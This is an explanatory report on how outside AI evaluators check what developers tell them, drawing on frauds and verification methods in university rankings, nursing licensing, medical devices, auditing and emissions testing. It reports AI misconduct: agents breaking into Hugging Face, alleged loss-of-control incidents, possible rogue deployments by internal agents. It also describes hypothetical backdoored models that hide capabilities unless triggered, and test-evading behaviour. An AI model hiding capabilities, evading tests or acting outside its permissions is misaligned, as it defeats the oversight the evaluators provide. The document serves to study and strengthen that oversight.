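# Verifying What AI Developers Tell Third-Party Evaluators

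## What does an outside evaluator take on the developer's word?

In third-party evaluation of AI, a person or organisation outside the company that built an AI system assesses the system or the safety practices around it. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train large models that write text and code and can work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. They also test the models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and an outside evaluator repeats, extends or criticises that testing. Interest in outside evaluation grew in 2026 after several incidents in which AI systems acted in ways their developers had not expected. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), executives of six companies signed a document that September pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

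An outside evaluator depends on the developer it is assessing for most of the facts. The developer decides which model the evaluator can question, runs the internal tests and writes the summary of them that the evaluator reads. Developer-supplied information means any document, record, test result, model access or statement that an evaluator receives from the developer it is assessing. Verification means establishing whether a statement is true, using evidence that does not depend on the word of whoever made it. Much of what evaluators do with developer-supplied information falls short of verification. They read it carefully, ask follow-up questions and look for contradictions. The problem is old by the field's standards. When OpenAI introduced an early report that it wrote with outside co-authors, it conceded that outsiders may struggle to verify whether a developer's systems live up to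 its stated principles. Third-party auditing was first on the report's list of ten remedies.

### Evaluators, documents and access

A few organisations do most of the work discussed here. METR, a nonprofit, studies the most advanced AI agents to judge whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. Transluce is a research nonprofit. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it is currently looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

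Two evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and the US CAISI (part of the standards agency NIST), are government bodies. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes how, under their earlier names, they jointly tested a Claude model's biological, cyber and software abilities in 2024. They too need the developer's consent. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute.

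Developers publish much of what they disclose in system cards and risk reports. A system card is the developer's own report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. NPR notes that it can include few details of how the developer reached its results. A risk report is an argument, with evidence, about how much risk the developer's models pose. Evaluators may also receive checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training. The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer.

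*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends questions and reads the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access opens some of the internals. The evaluator might see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or might fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data the evaluator chooses. White-box access opens all the internals, including the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

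With deeper access, evaluators can use probabilities to get a more precise estimate from fewer samples, fine-tune a model to draw out behaviour that ordinary questions leave dormant, and use white-box methods to find capabilities that questions miss altogether. Deeper access also creates more ways for the developer's secrets to leak. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box methods on closed models. That may be changing, since OpenAI signed an agreement in November for researchers at the firm Goodfire to study the internals of OpenAI's models.

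The taxonomy treats model access, information about the model and time as separate things, then combines them into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues believe that these levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though they admit the code leaves room for disagreement. They also doubt that one kind of access can replace another. An evaluator with the full training dataset may still miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger that switches a behaviour on) if they can only ask the model questions.

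For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reports having access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR reached the models through an API, a connection that carries text to the developer's servers and back. It could read every output, but it relied on OpenAI's word that the checkpoint was the final one and that the chain of thought was raw.

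### Six kinds of developer-supplied information

Charnock and colleagues sort the non-public information an evaluator might receive into training data, deployment settings, internal tests and safety measures. Two changes are worth making: broadening the settings to include the model's identity, and adding incidents and company decisions. This is because many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains.

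A black-box tester must first take the developer's word for which model it is testing and how that model is set up. The tester can notice that two models behave differently, and after release it can compare the public model with the one it tested. But it cannot see which checkpoint is behind the API or be sure what standing instructions (the system prompt) the developer has placed ahead of its questions. A model that fails to answer a question about pathogens may lack the knowledge or may be following the system prompt, and those explanations have very different implications for risk. Even when an honest developer labels the model accurately, the label can go out of date during the evaluation, because a model may change considerably in the weeks before release.

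Facts about training are harder for an evaluator to establish. By asking enough questions, an evaluator can show that a model knows about a topic, but not that the topic was absent from the training data. Questioning also reveals little about which behaviour the developer rewarded. The developer could disclose a list of excluded topics or estimates of how much hazardous material got past its filters, or it could let the evaluator run controlled searches of the dataset. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no leading company that had gone beyond the most basic level.

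An evaluator can compare the developer's internal test results with its own, but it cannot discover alone how many runs the developer left out, or whether the developer tested only with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous. METR has partly addressed this gap by obtaining an attestation, a formal statement for which the developer is accountable, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An attestation is useful, but the evaluator still relies on the developer's word.

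Black-box testing works best on safeguards, at least for showing that they can fail. An evaluator who gets past a filter has shown this without relying on the developer's word. The American and British institutes did so in 2024, when attempts to get around the Claude model's restrictions produced "answers that should have been prevented", as FedScoop reported. An evaluator who fails to get past the filter learns less, because a more skilled attacker might succeed. Questioning the model also doesn't reveal whether monitoring covers every internal use of it, or who reads the alerts.

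Past incidents may leave no trace in a model's answers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. California's attorney general has since alleged in a lawsuit that this was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Nobody could have reached or refuted that number by questioning the model.

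Outsiders can see that a developer released or delayed a model, but not who made the decision, what threshold they applied, or what the company did when a monitor raised an alarm. An evaluator needs internal records and conversations with staff to learn those facts.

### True, complete and sufficient

An evaluator given any of these kinds of statement should ask whether it is true, whether the disclosure is complete, and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. People often treat these as one question. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, makes nearly the same distinctions when it describes reviewers checking a developer's work for "accuracy, completeness, and soundness of reasoning".

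In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's February risk report. The report had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The model had already reached the ceiling of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could.

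That sentence was inaccurate. Five participants first gave an answer other than "unlikely", and Anthropic followed up with them. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five never directly answered the question. METR (2026) summarized this as the report having counted a missing response as a negative one.

Completeness was a separate problem. METR worried that staff might feel pressure to give reassuring answers in a follow-up conversation. It found no reason to suspect strong pressure in this case, but it had received only summaries of the conversations. Completeness is generally the hardest of the three to check, because the evaluator has to notice what is absent and can request only documents it suspects exist. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research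 group Nightingale, argues for interviewing employees because "they help you find your blind spots."

The survey would have been too weak as evidence even if Anthropic had described it perfectly. The lowest answer available to staff was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who chose it might have put the chance at 1 per cent or at 49, and METR objects in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that no number of such answers can show that a risk is very low. METR also thought the argument had a gap, because AI might dramatically speed up AI research while humans still set the direction, well short of full automation.

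METR graded the report's claims separately for adequacy of information, analytical rigour and its own agreement. None of these grades directly measures whether the underlying facts are true. METR also found Anthropic's published summaries generally consistent with what Anthropic told it privately. Comparing the two can reveal a mistake, as it did with the survey, but it can't independently confirm the facts because both accounts came from Anthropic.

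### Why testing the model may not settle the matter

Suppose that an invented developer states that it never trained its model to hide a capability. An evaluator asks the model 500 hard questions about virology, and it does badly. Perhaps the model is weak at virology. Or perhaps someone trained it to answer badly unless a particular phrase appears in the question. Both hypotheses predict a low score, so a low score barely separates them. If the evaluator began with a 10 per cent suspicion of hiding, and thinks a low score has a probability of 0.90 if the model is hiding the capability and 0.95 if it is weak, then Bayes' rule gives:

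(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.095

This testing has lowered the suspicion from 10 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. More questions will not help much unless one happens to contain the trigger phrase. Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors.

Fine-tuning or white-box access would improve the odds of exposing a hidden capability, but the developer's claim is about whether anyone tried to hide one during training. A capability that surfaced might have been hidden by accident, and someone might have tried to hide one even if none surfaced. To settle the claim, the evaluator needs the training records and some reason to believe they are genuine and complete.

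Evaluators now face claims of this type in practice. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to take on Apollo Research as an embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator who works inside the developer with access to internal systems and staff. Apollo will first assess the claim that "Training did not incentivize subversion," quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI has promised Apollo the models, checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training and conversations with researchers. Earlier evaluators had less evidence. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that METR asked it to confirm or deny, added to METR's confidence.

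### Why publication cannot replace checking

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing some safety-relevant information: malicious actors could use it, or it is commercially sensitive, as details of computing power and training are. The first reason is hard to dispute for information such as a collection of prompts that defeat a safety filter. The second is more convenient for the developer. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites a person with knowledge of past dealings who said that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk.

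Full publication would still leave most readers unable to judge the material. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a biological weapons test that may measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. A lay reader with every transcript could not tell which. Publication also does not make a statement true. Anthropic's sentence about its survey and the fact that five people had first answered differently were both public, but readers had no way to learn that one of the five never gave a direct answer to the question.

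Alternatively, an evaluator can see the private evidence and publish a conclusion. Buck, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, calls this "evidence-laundering", a term he says he does not mean as a criticism. The public then relies on the evaluator's word, which is an improvement only to the extent that the evaluator checked what the developer said. For this reason, some have proposed assurance levels, which are stated degrees of confidence that depend on the access and methods behind an assessment.

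### Reviewing an argument and building one

An evaluator can check the developer's case or make its own. The Frontier Model Forum uses "confirmation" for examining the developer's work and "robustness" for testing safety claims by different methods. An evaluator that checks the developer's case can find bad inferences and unsupported claims with fairly little effort. But it starts from the developer's choice of threats and evidence, and the documents it reads describe how safeguards are meant to work, which may differ from how they actually work.

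METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR chose the question, tested the models itself and made its own argument that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. However, its evidence was only partly independent, because the four companies supplied the models and much of the information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

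Outside evaluators will probably continue to rely on what developers tell them. Buck separates generating facts from analysing evidence, and suspects that outsiders should generate only a small share of the facts a risk analysis needs, with the company reporting the rest. If he is right, an evaluator that builds its own argument still has to decide which of the developer's statements to accept, but it can choose which ones its conclusion depends on.

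A small amount of outside evidence can still matter a lot. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but did not think the risk report established this. METR relied instead on its own evaluations of the model and on the model's months of public use without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science.

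## How have certifying bodies in other fields been misled by applicants' own records?

Licensing boards, product certifiers and financial auditors have long relied on applicants' records. Five well-documented cases show how that reliance can fail. They involve a university ranking, a trade in nursing diplomas, a breast implant, a payments company's bank balances and a diesel car.

An applicant's record can mislead in at least six ways:

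- A false record states something that never happened, such as a course the student never took.
- Selection leaves the reader with only the favourable records. An applicant might run a test ten times and submit the three best results.
- A prepared specimen does well because the applicant knows which item the examiner will test, or when.
- A change after the test means that the certificate describes a product the applicant no longer makes.
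- An omission removes a fact the reader needs, even if every remaining statement is true.
- An honest error comes from a misread instruction or an outdated method.

These problems overlap, and one file can contain several, but they are worth separating because a check that catches one may miss the rest. For example, proving that three test reports are genuine doesn't reveal the seven others that the applicant withheld. Intent matters much more for punishment than for detection, since a mistaken figure and an invented one can look identical on the form.

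### Columbia University's figures

U.S. News & World Report ranks American universities every year. A survey of college administrators supplies 20 per cent of each score, and the other 80 per cent comes from data the universities collect about themselves. In the 2022 edition Columbia University tied for second place, up from 18th in 1988.

Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, wondered what explained Columbia's rise in the U.S. News ranking. In *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (2022), he compared the figures Columbia had given U.S. News with those the university had published or filed elsewhere. He looked at four measures of students and faculty and found a discrepancy in each, always in Columbia's favour.

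The share of faculty who work full-time is the easiest to follow. Columbia told U.S. News that, leaving out the medical school, it had 1,601 full-time and 173 part-time faculty. By convention a part-timer counts as one third of a person, so the share is:

1,601 / (1,601 + 173/3) ≈ 96.5%

Columbia's filing with the federal government for autumn 2020 gave 1,583 full-time and 1,662 part-time:

1,583 / (1,583 + 1,662/3) ≈ 74.1%

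Nearly 1,500 part-time teachers appear in one count and not in the other. Thaddeus thought the few groups that U.S. News leaves out, such as faculty on unpaid leave, were too small to explain the gap. He called the gap puzzling and did not claim to know the cause.

Class sizes took Thaddeus more work to check. Columbia reported that 82.5 per cent of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students, the highest figure in the top 100. Every other Ivy League university published a breakdown of its class sizes in a standard form, the Common Data Set, but Columbia filled in the form and kept it internal. So Thaddeus built a spreadsheet of class enrolments from Columbia's online course directory, recovering old pages from the Internet Archive. He could not tell which of 939 graduate-level classes included undergraduates, so he calculated the percentage once with all of them and once with none.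 The true figure probably lay between 62.7 and 66.9 per cent. This range rests on some assumptions about who takes which courses, but 82.5 is so far outside it that they hardly matter.

Columbia's spending figures look more like selection. The university gave two accounts of the same year, and both added up to exactly $5,037,252,000. Its report to the Department of Education, which U.S. News used, listed $3.13 billion for instruction and nothing for patient care. Its own financial statements listed $2.06 billion for instruction and $1.22 billion for patient care. The ranking formula rewarded spending on instruction but not on patient care. Thaddeus allows that the two documents may follow different accounting rules, so both could be correct. But he points out that New York University, which also has a large medical centre, reported similar instruction figures in both of its documents.

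He found no inaccuracy in Columbia's graduation rates. Columbia had reported what U.S. News asked for, but U.S. News left transfer students out of its calculation, and they made up over 30 per cent of Columbia's incoming undergraduates in autumn 2020. Among students who entered in 2012–13, 96 per cent of non-transfers graduated within six years, against 85 per cent of transfers. Including transfers would have lowered Columbia's rate to 92 per cent and moved it from 6th place to 26th on that measure.

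U.S. News contacted Columbia in March 2022, the month after the analysis appeared, and asked it to substantiate some of its data. According to the broadcaster VOA, the publisher said Columbia had been "unable to provide satisfactory responses". Columbia first stood by its numbers, the trade publication Higher Ed Dive reported, then at the end of June withdrew from the next ranking. U.S. News took away Columbia's second-place ranking in July and ranked it 18th in September.

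Columbia University conceded two of the disputed figures in *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets* (2022) and blamed "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies". Its new figure for the share of classes with fewer than 20 students was 57 per cent, but this was for autumn 2021, a later period than the disputed figure covered. Columbia had also told U.S. News that 100 per cent of its full-time faculty held the highest degree in their field. The corrected figure was 95.3 per cent, and Thaddeus had calculated that it could be at most about 96. Columbia explained that it had relied on its own requirements for appointing people to each rank. Someone could well have made an honest error by treating a hiring rule as a head count, but U.S. News had no way to tell from the submission.

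Students sued Columbia over its submission of incorrect data. The university agreed to pay $9 million in a preliminary settlement (Reuters, *Columbia to pay $9 million to settle lawsuit*, 2025), which did not require it to admit wrongdoing (TaxProf Blog, *Columbia settles class action lawsuit over its submission of incorrect data*, 2025).

The federal government publishes every university's count of part-time faculty, so anyone could have exposed the problem by comparing its figure for Columbia, 1,662, with the 173 in Columbia's submission. Full-time faculty counted for only 1 per cent of the ranking, so the error barely affected Columbia's place, but a gap that size should have prompted questions about the rest of the submission. The check was clearly feasible, since Thaddeus did it for the whole top 100.

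### Real schools, false diplomas

An American state nursing board requires proof that an applicant has completed an approved course and passed the national licensing exam. It relies on a diploma and a transcript as proof of the course. Florida nursing schools sold these documents to people who had not done the coursework, in a fraud that federal investigators named Operation Nightingale.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudulent Nursing Diploma Scheme Leads to Federal Convictions* attributes more than 7,600 false diplomas to two real schools, the Palm Beach School of Nursing and Quisqueya School of Nursing, both of which Florida had at one time approved. A board that examined one of these diplomas for forgery would have found the applicant's correct name on a diploma that the named school had issued. Primary-source verification, in which a board checks a credential with the body that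 issued it, works against an applicant who prints a diploma at home, but it would not have helped much here. At Palm Beach, the jury convicted the registrar, who would normally be the person answering the board's questions.

The exam was the only evidence the schools did not control. About a third of the buyers in the first phase of the case passed, according to Morgan Lewis' *Fraud scheme alert for healthcare providers* (2023). Both schools closed because too many of their students were failing. But the exam revealed much less about a school owner named Carleen Noreus. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Owner of Two South Florida Nursing Schools Pleads Guilty* attributes 2,956 false diplomas to her between April 2018 and October 2025, and says that about 2,274 of the recipients (77 per cent) passed. The figure does not show how many attempts they needed, but a board that looked only for schools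 with very low pass rates might have missed hers.

Passing the exam also doesn't establish that an applicant completed the training listed on their diploma. Someone can learn enough to answer exam questions without ever having treated a patient under supervision. Florida requires half of a nursing curriculum to be hands-on training, according to Black Enterprise's *Another Fake Nursing License Revoked As ‘Operation Nightingale’ Continues*, and the exam could not show whether applicants had done it.

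If a board had picked twenty of a school's graduates and asked the hospitals and clinics where they had supposedly trained, it would have found no record of those who had bought their credentials, unless the hospitals and clinics were corrupt as well. This seems feasible for a sample, though expensive for every applicant. Some cases needed much less checking. Connecticut licensed one nurse on the basis of a "bridge" programme, meant to turn a practical nurse into a registered nurse, and investigators later established that the programme did not exist. A phone call to Florida's regulator might have revealed this.

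Other sellers left small oddities in the paperwork. WMAR-2 News' *Laurel man sent to federal prison for selling phony nursing diplomas* describes a man who told buyers to leave the graduation date blank on their exam applications so that he could backdate it. A real graduate could usually have filled in that date. He and a partner had earlier sold papers from a Virginia school, and when the school lost its licence they altered the dates so that buyers appeared to have studied there beforehand.

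None of this exposed the Florida scheme. Isaac Bledsoe, a federal agent on the case, says the investigation began with a tip about someone who had asked a relative for a loan of around $16,000 to buy a nursing diploma. He says in AMAC's *$250M Fake Nursing Diploma Scam Exposed* that an undercover agent with no healthcare background then approached the sellers and bought a diploma for $16,000. Noreus's part in the trade continued for more than two years after the first phase of the case became public in January 2023. WUSF's *After selling 2,900 fake nursing school diplomas* (2026) reports that a judge sentenced her in September 2026 to seven years and three months in prison.

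### PIP's breast implants

Under European law, the manufacturer of a high-risk medical device hired a notified body, a private certifier that a government had authorised, to examine the design file and the factory's quality system before the device went on sale. Governments did not have to test the device themselves. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland of Germany.

PIP's file described implants containing medical-grade silicone, but the factory filled many of them with a cheaper industrial gel. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before they left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). The certificate therefore covered a different product from the one surgeons were using. The same problem arises when a manufacturer changes its product after a test.

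TÜV made eight visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them beforehand. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that his staff hid the evidence of the unapproved gel before TÜV arrived. French inspectors discovered the industrial silicone in March 2010, after surgeons reported that an unusual number of the implants were rupturing.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV for €40,000. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017), she argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that the silicone was not medical grade. Checking those records could plausibly have been the single decisive check. A company can hide drums of gel for a day, but PIP would have had to forge years of purchases to make its supplies match its output, and the approved supplier would have had its own sales figures. The obvious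 alternative was to take a finished implant from a hospital shelf and analyse its contents. TÜV did neither, though both checks were feasible at the time.

TÜV argued that PIP had deceived it too, and that its job was to assess a quality system, not to hunt for fraud or test implants. Courts disagreed about this for years. In 2013 a French court in Toulon held that TÜV was liable whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. German courts found for TÜV, as did a French appeal court in 2015.

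Schmitt's case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to inspect unannounced, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but had to act once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The barristers Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the judgment left compensation to national courts. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. France's highest court quashed the 2015 decision in 2018, and a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021.

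The European ruling is a reasonable reading of the directive, but under it a certifier could do everything the law generally required without ever finding out what was in the implant.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to hold about €1.9 billion in trust accounts in Asia, most recently at two banks in the Philippines. Its auditor, EY, had approved its financial statements for a decade. An auditor would normally test such a claim by asking the bank directly for the balance, a step called external confirmation.

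The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that, from 2016 to 2018, EY did not check directly with a bank in Singapore where Wirecard said it held large sums. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from the trustee who supposedly looked after the money. If the report is right, EY had evidence from someone other than Wirecard, but not from the bank, which would have known whether the money was there.

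Journalists at the same newspaper had been questioning Wirecard's accounts for years. Under pressure, the company's supervisory board hired another firm, KPMG, to investigate, and in April 2020 KPMG said it could not establish whether the trust balances existed. That June, both Philippine banks said that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents bearing their names were false. Wirecard conceded that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within the week.

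A letter to the bank would probably have been enough in Singapore, where the bank could have replied that it held no such money. It might not have been enough in the Philippines, where one of the banks suspended an employee whose signature appeared on the documents. A confirmation request sent through a contact the audited company suggested may reach just such an employee. The auditor had to send the request to the bank's head office through a contact it had found itself. This was feasible, and the company's story collapsed when the question did reach the head offices.

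EY said that Wirecard was an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world, and that even extended audit procedures may not uncover such collusion. That is true of some frauds, and it is a partial defense for missing the Philippine forgeries, but a much weaker one for any year in which EY didn't ask the bank. Germany's audit regulator concluded in 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

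### Volkswagen's software

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate that the car's emissions are within legal limits. It gets the certificate largely by running its own laboratory tests, in which the car runs on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. It must also tell the regulator about any software that weakens the emissions controls in particular conditions.

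Volkswagen submitted good test results for its diesel cars without disclosing some of their software. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. These readings could reveal an emissions test, because a car tested on rollers follows a predictable driving pattern and nobody steers it. The software switched the emissions controls fully on when the readings matched a test and turned them down on the road, where the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The agency counted roughly 482,000 such cars in the United States.

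Those laboratory measurements were accurate. The cars did run that cleanly on the rollers, so even the most careful check of the results would have revealed nothing.

In the spring of 2013, engineers at West Virginia University put portable emissions equipment in the boots of three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid for the work and was not looking for fraud. The engineers reported in May 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta had exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so faulty equipment was an unlikely explanation. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars, but California's regulator tested the repaired ones and they still failed. Volkswagen admitted the deception only when regulators refused to certify its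 next year's models.

Volkswagen had also altered cars already on the road. In the statement of facts accompanying its 2017 guilty plea, the company acknowledged updating the software so it could use the steering angle to recognise a test more reliably, while presenting the update to regulators and owners as an improvement. It paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

Regulators could have run the check that mattered, a road test, years earlier. The agency already used the portable equipment on heavy trucks. It had good reason to, because several truck engine makers had settled charges in 1998 over software that behaved in much the same way.

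### What known frauds can't show

These cases are known only because someone discovered them, and luck played a large part. If the relative had lent the $16,000 without mentioning it, or the engineers had chosen three other cars, two of the cases might have come out much later or not at all. The cases therefore show how records can mislead, but not how often they do.

The number of frauds that become public doesn't show how many applicants lie. Among 1,000 applicants, five frauds would become public if ten lied and the authorities caught half of them, or if 100 lied and the authorities caught one in twenty.

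The same problem affects judgments about which check would have worked, because anyone can name a check that would have caught a fraud once they know how it was done. Comparing two filings exposes an applicant who tells different recipients different things, but it misses one who gives everybody the same false number, and that applicant is also less likely to become a case study.

Thaddeus came closer than most to measuring how often universities misreport, because he compared full-time faculty figures for the whole top 100 instead of just one suspect. Most universities gave U.S. News and the government similar numbers, and Columbia's gap was by far the largest. That is somewhat reassuring, though only about one statistic in one year. The student-faculty ratios were less reassuring, because all of the top ten universities appeared to leave out graduate students who share their teachers with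 undergraduates, though the guidelines say to count them. This may be why Columbia's scandal was not mainly about that ratio.

Even after investigators expose a fraud, the number of known cases depends on how hard people look. Nearly 100 nurses in Connecticut have given up or lost their licences since Operation Nightingale began, according to Black Enterprise. Morgan Lewis earlier counted at least 45 suspended or revoked licences in Maryland. But in April 2025 Maryland's legislative auditors criticised the state's nursing board for doing too little to investigate hundreds of nurses who may have used false credentials, WMAR-2 News reported. The two totals therefore don't show which state licensed more nurses who had bought their credentials.

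## Which checks on self-reported records work in other fields?

Certifiers can check an applicant's claims by asking the body that issued a document, asking an outsider who knows the fact, repeating a measurement, or looking for records the applicant left out. Most of these procedures are based on long professional practice and on reasoning about who could have tampered with the evidence. Few have been tested in controlled experiments. The main exception is an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which measured how often auditors reported falsely and what happened when their incentives changed.

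### Asking the school that issued the diploma

The Educational Commission for Foreign Medical Graduates (ECFMG), which certifies doctors who trained outside the United States, has used primary-source verification since 1986, checking diplomas directly with the medical schools that issued them. ECFMG's *Verification of Credentials* describes the steps:

1. Staff compare the applicant's diploma with verified samples in a reference library, which also holds official signatures and seals.
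2. If the format matches, ECFMG contacts the school directly and asks whether the diploma is genuine. It can do this in ten languages.
3. When the answer arrives, staff review that too. ECFMG accepts it only if it came straight from the school, and the library lists the officials each school has authorised to sign.

The first step catches crude forgeries. A forger with a real diploma to copy might get past it, but would then have to intercept ECFMG's letter or bribe the official who answers it. ECFMG's *Medical Education Credentials* (2026) also requires the school to send the final transcript directly, so the applicant cannot alter it. ECFMG may repeat the whole check at any time.

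American hospitals and laboratories do something similar with their staff. The Joint Commission, which accredits them, expects a laboratory to check any legally required licence with the issuing agency when it hires someone and again at each renewal. The Joint Commission's *Primary Source Verification* allows the laboratory to do this by post, through a secure website, or by telephone if it documents the call, but not by accepting the licence from the employee. The laboratory may verify these employees' education however it thinks appropriate. That leaves a gap, because an agency that licensed someone because of a false diploma will truthfully confirm the licence.

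Checking every diploma with the school that issued it would be slow, so the Joint Commission lets hospitals use "designated equivalent sources", agencies whose information is identical to the issuer's. To confirm graduation from a foreign medical school, a hospital may use one such agency, ECFMG, which itself relied on the school. This is probably sensible, since ECFMG sees far more foreign diplomas than any hospital does, but a mistake at ECFMG would then reach every hospital that asked.

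A licence also needs checking more than once, because a medical board can suspend it the day after a hospital verifies it. *Corrections, Clarifications and Policy Changes* (2025), from NCQA, which accredits health insurers, lists a review at least every 30 calendar days as one way to monitor sanctions and expired credentials.

Foreign institutions occasionally cannot or will not verify a doctor's training. Credentialing Resource Center's *Ask the expert* advises hospitals in this situation to document their attempts and then contact people who know about the training. This is corroboration, meaning support from a second source that is only partly independent, since the applicant may have suggested whom to contact.

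ECFMG's description of its process doesn't include a count of the forgeries it catches, so the case for the process rests mainly on reasoning. A forger who prints a convincing diploma must also corrupt or impersonate a medical school. The check fails if the school itself is selling the diplomas, as in the Florida nursing fraud.

### Why auditors rank outside evidence first

A financial auditor gives an opinion on accounts that the company wrote, using evidence that comes largely from the company's own staff. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* ranks evidence by how easily someone could have distorted it:

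- Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone.
- Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly.
- Original documents are more reliable than copies.
- The company's own information is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it, such as limits on who can change a record.

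A bank usually has less reason than its customer to exaggerate the customer's balance, and if the bank sends its letter straight to the auditor, the finance director can't edit it. The source's knowledge matters as much as its independence, because a company's landlord, for example, may be honest but not know how much money the company has in Singapore.

The PCAOB also warns that more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality. Ten spreadsheets from one faulty database will match each other but share its errors. Watching staff at work shows only what they do during the visit, and they may behave differently when an auditor is in the room.

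Auditors can never conclude that a control works, or that it doesn't, just from talking to the company's staff. The management representation letter is limited for the same reason. In it, a company's managers confirm in writing that they have given the auditor complete information and accept responsibility for the accounts. Auditors must obtain this letter, but it can't replace other evidence, because it is signed by the same people whose statements the auditor is checking. A manager who would invent a bank balance would presumably sign the letter too. The letter does commit managers to specific statements, which makes it harder for them to claim later that they misunderstood, and it may remind an honest manager of something they forgot. The attestation that METR obtained from OpenAI has much the same strengths and the same weakness.

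Many auditors outside the United States follow international standards that take a similar approach, including ISA 500 on evidence and ISA 505 on confirmations. In August the IAASB (2026), the board that writes these standards, proposed a new ISA 500 with stronger requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable, and asked for comments by 15 December 2026. The board aims for a final version in the last quarter of 2027 and a revised ISA 505 early in 2028 (IAASB, *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026).

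### Asking the bank

External confirmation is the auditing equivalent of primary-source verification. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* sets the current American rules, which apply to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

The auditor first chooses which balances to confirm and finds someone at the bank who would know them. In choosing that person, the auditor should consider anything they have learned that suggests the person has a reason to mislead or isn't independent of the company. The auditor can then state the balance and ask the bank to agree or disagree, or leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in. A blank form may produce better evidence, because a busy clerk can't simply tick a box, but fewer recipients reply.

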